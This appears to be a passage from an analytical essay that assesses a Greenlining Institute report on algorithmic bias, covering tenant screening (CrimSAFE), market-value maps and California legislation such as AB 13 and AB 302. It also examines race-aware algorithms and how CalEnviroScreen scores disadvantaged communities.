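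Le and Moya cite an analysis in which the algorithm was more likely to lower poorer pupils' grades from their teachers' predictions. There were no exam results to compare with. If teachers in poorer areas overestimated grades by more than other teachers did, even an accurate algorithm would have lowered their pupils' grades more often. Le and Moya's complaint about the use of past results is stronger, because a pupil could lose a grade she deserved even if the algorithm treated rich and poor pupils alike on average. After a public outcry, Ofqual dropped the algorithm and pupils received their teachers' grades.

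### CrimSAFE and the landlord's filters

CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product from the data company CoreLogic, works much like a search filter, although Le and Moya describe it as using criminal records to determine who is a good tenant. The landlord fills in a grid with 36 kinds of offence and chooses how far back to count convictions (up to 99 years) and charges (up to seven). CrimSAFE then searches more than half a billion criminal records and reports whether an applicant has any that match.

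*Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the trial judgment from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, describes the case behind the report's example. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to walk or talk. In April 2016 her landlord, WinnResidential, rejected him because the CrimSAFE software had found a record. WinnResidential had set the software to hide the details from its leasing staff, and Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge. In April 2017 a Pennsylvania court told her that prosecutors were no longer pursuing it. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail that June and later paid $50,000 to settle a discrimination complaint. Le and Moya call him a 14-year-old, but he had a driver's licence; they may have confused his age with the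 year of his arrest, 2014.

When the report appeared, Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, were suing CoreLogic, arguing that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants. After a ten-day trial in 2022, the judge ruled in July 2023 that CoreLogic had not denied anyone housing, because the landlord chose the filters and made the decision. Le and Moya do not mention that the filter also had a benefit. It reported a criminal record for only 6% of applicants, while CoreLogic's unfiltered product reported one for 14% of the same pool. CoreLogic did lose on a credit-reporting claim, because for several months it refused to release Mikhail's file without a power of attorney, which he was incapable of granting.

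On appeal, the Second Circuit reversed the credit-reporting award and upheld CoreLogic's other wins against Arroyo in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2026). The judges accepted that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a screening company, but held that CoreLogic had not directly caused this refusal and that the Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue. They did not decide whether the screening excluded more Black or Latino applicants. The U.S. Department of Justice had supported the plaintiffs in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

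The companies' own statements make the division of responsibility seem less clear. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic promised to give landlords' staff "an accept/decline leasing decision". WinnResidential told Connecticut's human-rights commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal records and trusted CoreLogic's results. After the appeal, a rejected tenant has a better chance against the landlord than against the screening company, at least where the landlord controls the settings, as WinnResidential did.

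Le and Moya also state that over 90% of landlords use tenant-screening algorithms, citing a 2020 article in The Markup. That figure needs careful reading because a background check does not always involve an automated decision. A landlord might, for example, buy an unfiltered list of criminal records and assess the applicants herself.

### Market maps in Detroit and Indianapolis

The Market Value Analysis sorts a city's neighbourhoods by the strength of their housing markets, using data such as home prices, vacancies, foreclosures and homeownership. Le and Moya write that more than 25 cities use it and that its developer encourages cities to invest in stronger markets first, to get more from each public dollar. The variables they list do not include race, but past redlining held down home prices in Black neighbourhoods, and the analysis treats low prices as a sign of a weak market.

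Le and Moya's account of Detroit relies on a 2020 article by the geographer Sara Safransky. They write that officials used the analysis to justify cutting water and sewage services and withholding redevelopment money in weak markets, which were the city's poorest and Blackest neighbourhoods. The officials might have made the same cuts without the analysis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee overlooked this possibility when it wrote that the algorithm itself "redirected critical funding" away from those neighbourhoods.

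The evidence for Indianapolis is weaker than the report's main text implies. Le and Moya write there that the recommendations from the analysis made home repair, small-business support and foreclosure prevention unavailable in the most distressed neighbourhoods, but in an endnote they say only that the city's plan "appears to follow" the recommendations. They also mention in the endnote that the method recommends job training and social services for distressed areas, so these places were supposed to get a different kind of help. That is a fairer account of the policy, though job training does not meet the need for home repair.

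A city could use the same map to send most of its money to the weakest markets. The harm that Le and Moya describe therefore depends on how officials use the ranking to allocate money, and more accurate house price data would not remove it.

### The missing counts

The 2023 settlement in Arkansas also required the state to track key statistics, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. These records could help show which people lost the most care, which the first lawsuit left open. Legal Aid could prove that the software miscalculated and that people had no useful way to object, but measuring an effect by race or sex requires figures for everyone in the programme. CoreLogic had figures on how many applicants its products flagged, but the case still ended without a finding on race.

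De Liban told the court that it had taken "hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars" to expose the error in Jacobs's case. When nobody can spend that much time and money, the public record may not show that a system is faulty.

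## What the report recommended and what became of it in law

Le and Moya end their report with three recommendations. First, they want laws that require impact assessments and data audits, and regulators with the money and expertise to check them. In an impact assessment, a system's maker or user evaluates in writing its purpose, data, risks and effects on different groups. In a data audit, a third party examines the system and its data for bias. Second, they want legal protection for race-aware algorithms, which receive data on race so that developers can find and correct unequal errors. Third, they want governments to practice "algorithmic greenlining", which means designing systems that direct resources to disadvantaged communities.

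The institute sponsored two California bills to promote assessments. Only one became law, and it requires a yearly list of the high-risk systems that state agencies use, but no assessments.

### How AB 13 lost its requirements

Le and Moya expected obstacles because people disagreed about how much developers should disclose, no law required the checks, regulators might lack the skill and money to carry them out, and affected communities were often left out.

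The disagreement over disclosure arose immediately with Assembly Bill 13 (AB 13), by Assemblymember Ed Chau. The report did not inspire the bill, which began as an exact copy of one that had died in committee in 2020, according to CDIA (2021), a consumer data industry trade association that opposed AB 13. The first version would have required any California business that gave people a program or device using an automated decision system to test it continually for bias and assess its discriminatory effects, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ed Chau's *AB 13 Fact Sheet* (2021).

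On 25 March 2021 Chau dropped the bill's duties on businesses in general and replaced them with rules for state purchasing. The California Legislature's *2021 Bill Text CA A.B. 13* (2021) shows the bill's subject changing from "personal rights" to "public contracts". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021) explains that a bid to supply a high-risk system would have had to include an impact assessment to count. The purchasing agency would then have had to write its own plan for reducing disparate impacts, and the state would have published both documents.

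A coalition of business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that these rules would expose trade secrets, slow down purchasing and shut out small companies. It also complained that the bill's definition of an automated decision system covered a pocket calculator, which turns two numbers into one. The Assembly committee's staff replied that the definition required an output with fewer dimensions than the inputs, and that adding two lengths gives another length. That answer works for addition, but a spreadsheet that calculates body-mass index from height and weight does reduce two dimensions to one. A later version of the bill exempted calculators and spreadsheets by name.

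The staff had a better answer on trade secrets. They said that the bill did not require the state to publish trade secrets, and that the state should not use a product for important decisions if the company could not explain it well enough to complete an assessment.

By June the bill told agencies only to "encourage" bidders to submit assessments. The coalition still objected that bidders who left one out would be at a disadvantage. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out in *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021) that making assessments mandatory for everyone would also solve that problem. Consumer Reports had wanted a stronger bill even before this change. It asked for a ban on AI profiling in decisions about access to basic services such as housing and health care, repeat evaluations when vendors changed their software, an independent body to review assessments, and coverage of systems that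 agencies built themselves.

In September 2021 CalChamber (2021) announced that AB 13 would not advance that year and credited its coalition's opposition. Lawmakers later replaced the bill's text with provisions on an unrelated subject.

### What lawmakers took from the report

The clearest use of the report in the legislative record is a sentence about Detroit by the Senate committee's staff. *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)*, the Greenlining Institute's fact sheet for the weakened bill, cites the report for three examples: Michigan's fraud accusations, Arkansas's home-care cuts and Detroit's market map. The committee's staff used the same three examples but cited the report only for Detroit, crediting press articles for Michigan and Arkansas.

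The committee's sentence on Detroit, which blames the algorithm itself for the lost funding, is nearly identical to the one in the fact sheet, so the committee probably took this overstatement from there and not from the report. Two years later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) repeated the sentence and its footnote.

These citations show that the report reached the staff who advised legislators, at least through the sponsor's summary, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

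AB 302, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, kept only AB 13's inventory of high-risk systems in state government. AB 13 had passed the Assembly by 52 votes to 16. AB 302 had no known opponents and passed by 79 to 0, most likely because it imposed no requirements on companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2023.

### From no high-risk systems to six

AB 302 covers systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those about housing, jobs, credit, education, health care and criminal justice. It exempts the courts, the Legislature and the University of California. The state must describe the data each system uses, any research on how well it works, any safeguards against bias and any way to contest a decision.

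The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported that 198 of 204 agencies had answered its survey and that none used a high-risk system. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, found this hard to reconcile with earlier estimates by legislative staff that a proposal to make state agencies assess such algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

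In June 2026 the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* listed six systems in use.

| System and user | What it does | How people can object |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (prisons and parole) | Scores a prisoner's needs, partly from an interview, and recommends programmes such as drug treatment | Staff can override the score |
| California Static Risk Assessment (prisons and parole) | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release from age, gender and criminal record; the highest score bars people from some reentry programmes | They must appeal to the county that reported the record, because the prison department cannot change an automated score |
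| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System (parole) | Recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end someone's parole | Parole agents can override it if they give reasons |
| Proctorio (California State University) | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | Students can appeal |
| Turnitin AI detector (California State University) | Estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a student's work | Staff review flagged work before any discipline, and students can appeal |
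| Thomson Reuters fraud detection (unemployment benefits) | Scores claims for the risk of fraud | Staff review the output, and claimants can go before a judge |

The inventory also describes two systems that were not in use. One, still in development, was meant to check whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children. The other was a chatbot for screening job applicants, which the university had tried and dropped.

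Agencies had already been using some of the software behind the increase from none to six. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a story by CalMatters, the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The unemployment agency's fraud detection had paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

The Department of Technology attributed the higher count to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the department interviewed only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. The interviews could confirm or remove entries but not identify agencies that had wrongly answered no. The increase must have started with agencies answering the survey differently.

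Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had first reported as high-risk. They generally argued that the software had no material effect on individuals or did not produce the kind of simple output the law covers. Their argument is easy to accept for two traffic research tools and a cybersecurity product, but harder to judge for the Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", which the agency said only compiled data. The Department of Technology agreed with all seven withdrawals.

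The inventory gives no error rates by race for any of the six systems. In the Turnitin entry, the university acknowledges outside studies that found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers, but it lists no bias audit among its safeguards. A student therefore can't learn from the inventory how often the software wrongly flags students like her.

### Whether disclosure is enough

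Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and technology policy, called AB 302 a failed experiment in a July 2026 CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use*. They had requested the data behind the first inventory and received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They write that agencies still report on themselves and face no checks or penalties. They name two systems missing from the new list, one of which has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians, the same kind of decision that went wrong in Arkansas.

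Copeland and Glaberson also object to transparency rules in general. They argue that such rules start from the premise that agencies may use these systems, then create an expensive bureaucracy that makes the systems harder to remove.

Five months earlier, Siegel Singh (2026) had defended inventories in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* and blamed California's failure on a lack of technical staff. She pointed out that the federal government has published inventories since 2021, though many agencies left systems out at first.

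More technical staff could write a better survey and spot doubtful answers. But under AB 302 each agency decides whether its own system is high-risk, so Copeland and Glaberson are right about this law's main weakness. Their general argument against transparency is less convincing, because legislators and lawyers need to know that a system exists before they can ban or challenge it. A direct restriction has also proved hard to pass. KPBS reported that a bill to stop state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems died in the Legislature in May 2026.

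### Rules for private companies

AB 302 does not cover the private lenders, employers and landlords who use many of the systems the report describes. In 2023, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331, which would have required such users to conduct impact assessments and notify the people affected. The bill stalled in a committee that reviews costs.

Greenlining supported her later bill, AB 1018, which Ward co-authored. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025) would have added to the state's employment discrimination law and amended its main civil rights law for businesses. It would have required developers to evaluate their systems, and users to notify people and give them a way to appeal. Business groups, including the Chamber, opposed it as too broad and too expensive. The bill passed the Assembly in June 2025, but that year's session ended without a final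 vote in the Senate.

Private companies do face new rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. Le joined its first board in March 2021, a month after the report appeared. When the Chamber's coalition campaigned against AB 13, it told senators to wait for the agency's rules. But those rules were to cover businesses' use of automated decisions, so they could not have replaced a bill about state purchasing.

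The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. These parts apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. A business must tell people beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

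The business must also assess the risks to privacy, but it does not have to publish the assessment or measure errors by race. None of the duties on automated decisions apply to an employer whose staff understand a score, review it properly and have the authority to reject it.

The report did not necessarily prompt the agency's rules. In November 2020, three months before the report was published, voters had ordered the agency to write them, and Le had left the board before it adopted the final version in July 2025. As a board member, he had a say in the drafting, but that is weaker evidence of the report's influence than the citations in the Senate analyses. In January 2022, Gore-Mann and Le also presented Greenlining's argument about redlining and algorithms to the state's reparations task force.

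### Race-aware algorithms after the admissions ruling

Le and Moya recommended that companies measure their systems' results for each protected group. They also proposed safe harbours, which would protect a company from liability if it used data on race under agreed conditions. They expected resistance from companies afraid of lawsuits and from people who object to collecting such data at all. Even supporters disagree about whether software should use race only in training or also when making decisions.

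Greenlining developed the idea in *Race Aware Algorithms* (Lee, 2023), which cites the report. The report's influence is clear here, but only within the institute. Lee proposes five principles and five policy recommendations. She presents her timeline as provisional because the plan depends on better transparency and reliable data on race. Her proposals therefore need the kind of disclosure that AB 13 failed to secure.

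In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. After that decision, a college would struggle to defend the race-aware admissions model that Le and Moya recommend. Le responded that the ruling still allows some uses of demographic data, particularly to test systems for bias and make them fairer and more accurate.

His argument is strongest for testing algorithms for bias. Obermeyer's team, for example, used data on race to find the bias but left race out of the corrected models. A lender that scored Black and White applicants by different formulas would come much closer to what the court rejected.

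Even testing carries some risk if a company acts on the results too late. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern, after candidates had taken it. A company is safer if it compares several models before it uses any on real applicants.

### How CalEnviroScreen chooses neighbourhoods

The report's example of algorithmic greenlining dates from 2012, when the institute successfully campaigned for a law that directs a quarter of the money from California's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund to disadvantaged communities. The state built CalEnviroScreen to identify these communities. According to Le and Moya, they have since received more than $3 billion. Le and Moya recommend writing similar equity measures into other public algorithms, but name several barriers, including profit-seeking, legal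 limits on using race, and the difficulty of defining and measuring equity.

CalEnviroScreen avoids the legal limits because race is not among its inputs. The version in the report scores about 8,000 census tracts, which are small areas with a few thousand residents each, on 20 indicators:

1. The state ranks all the tracts on each indicator, such as diesel pollution or unemployment, and converts the ranks to percentiles.
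2. It averages the pollution indicators into a "pollution burden". Nearby hazards, such as waste sites, count half as much as direct exposures, such as dirty air.
3. It averages the health and socioeconomic indicators into "population characteristics".
4. It rescales both results to a maximum of 10 and multiplies them, which gives a score of up to 100.

The highest-scoring quarter of tracts qualify as disadvantaged. The score is the product of two parts, and combining them another way could change which tracts qualify, as an example with two hypothetical tracts shows.

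| Invented figures | Pollution burden | Population characteristics | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tract A | 9.0 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 6.5 |
| Tract B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 6.2 |

If only one more tract can qualify, B gets the money if the state multiplies the scores, and A gets it if the state averages them. The right method depends on whether a very polluted place should qualify when its residents are relatively healthy and well off, which cannot be settled by measuring air or poverty.

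In *Mitigating allocative tradeoffs and harms in an environmental justice data tool* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2024), Huynh and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They rebuilt CalEnviroScreen from public data and found that small changes to the model could change whether about 16% of tracts qualified as disadvantaged. They estimated that qualifying roughly doubled a tract's funding, which added about $2 billion across all qualifying tracts over four years. They recommended that the state publish tests of how sensitive the results are to its choices.

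Le and Moya call CalEnviroScreen's data "irrefutable" in showing that pollution and poverty are worst in Black and Brown communities. The audit does not overturn that broad pattern, which can hold across thousands of tracts even if many near the cut-off move across it. But funding depends on the cut-off, and the results near it are open to dispute. Le and Moya say that choosing what an algorithm predicts requires "subjective value judgments", and so does designing a score meant to help.

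A resident of tract A who wanted to challenge the choice would not find CalEnviroScreen in the June 2026 inventory. AB 302 covers systems that materially affect people, and the state could argue that CalEnviroScreen only scores places. But when Ward argued for AB 302, he listed California's climate investments among the decisions that automated systems already helped the state make.
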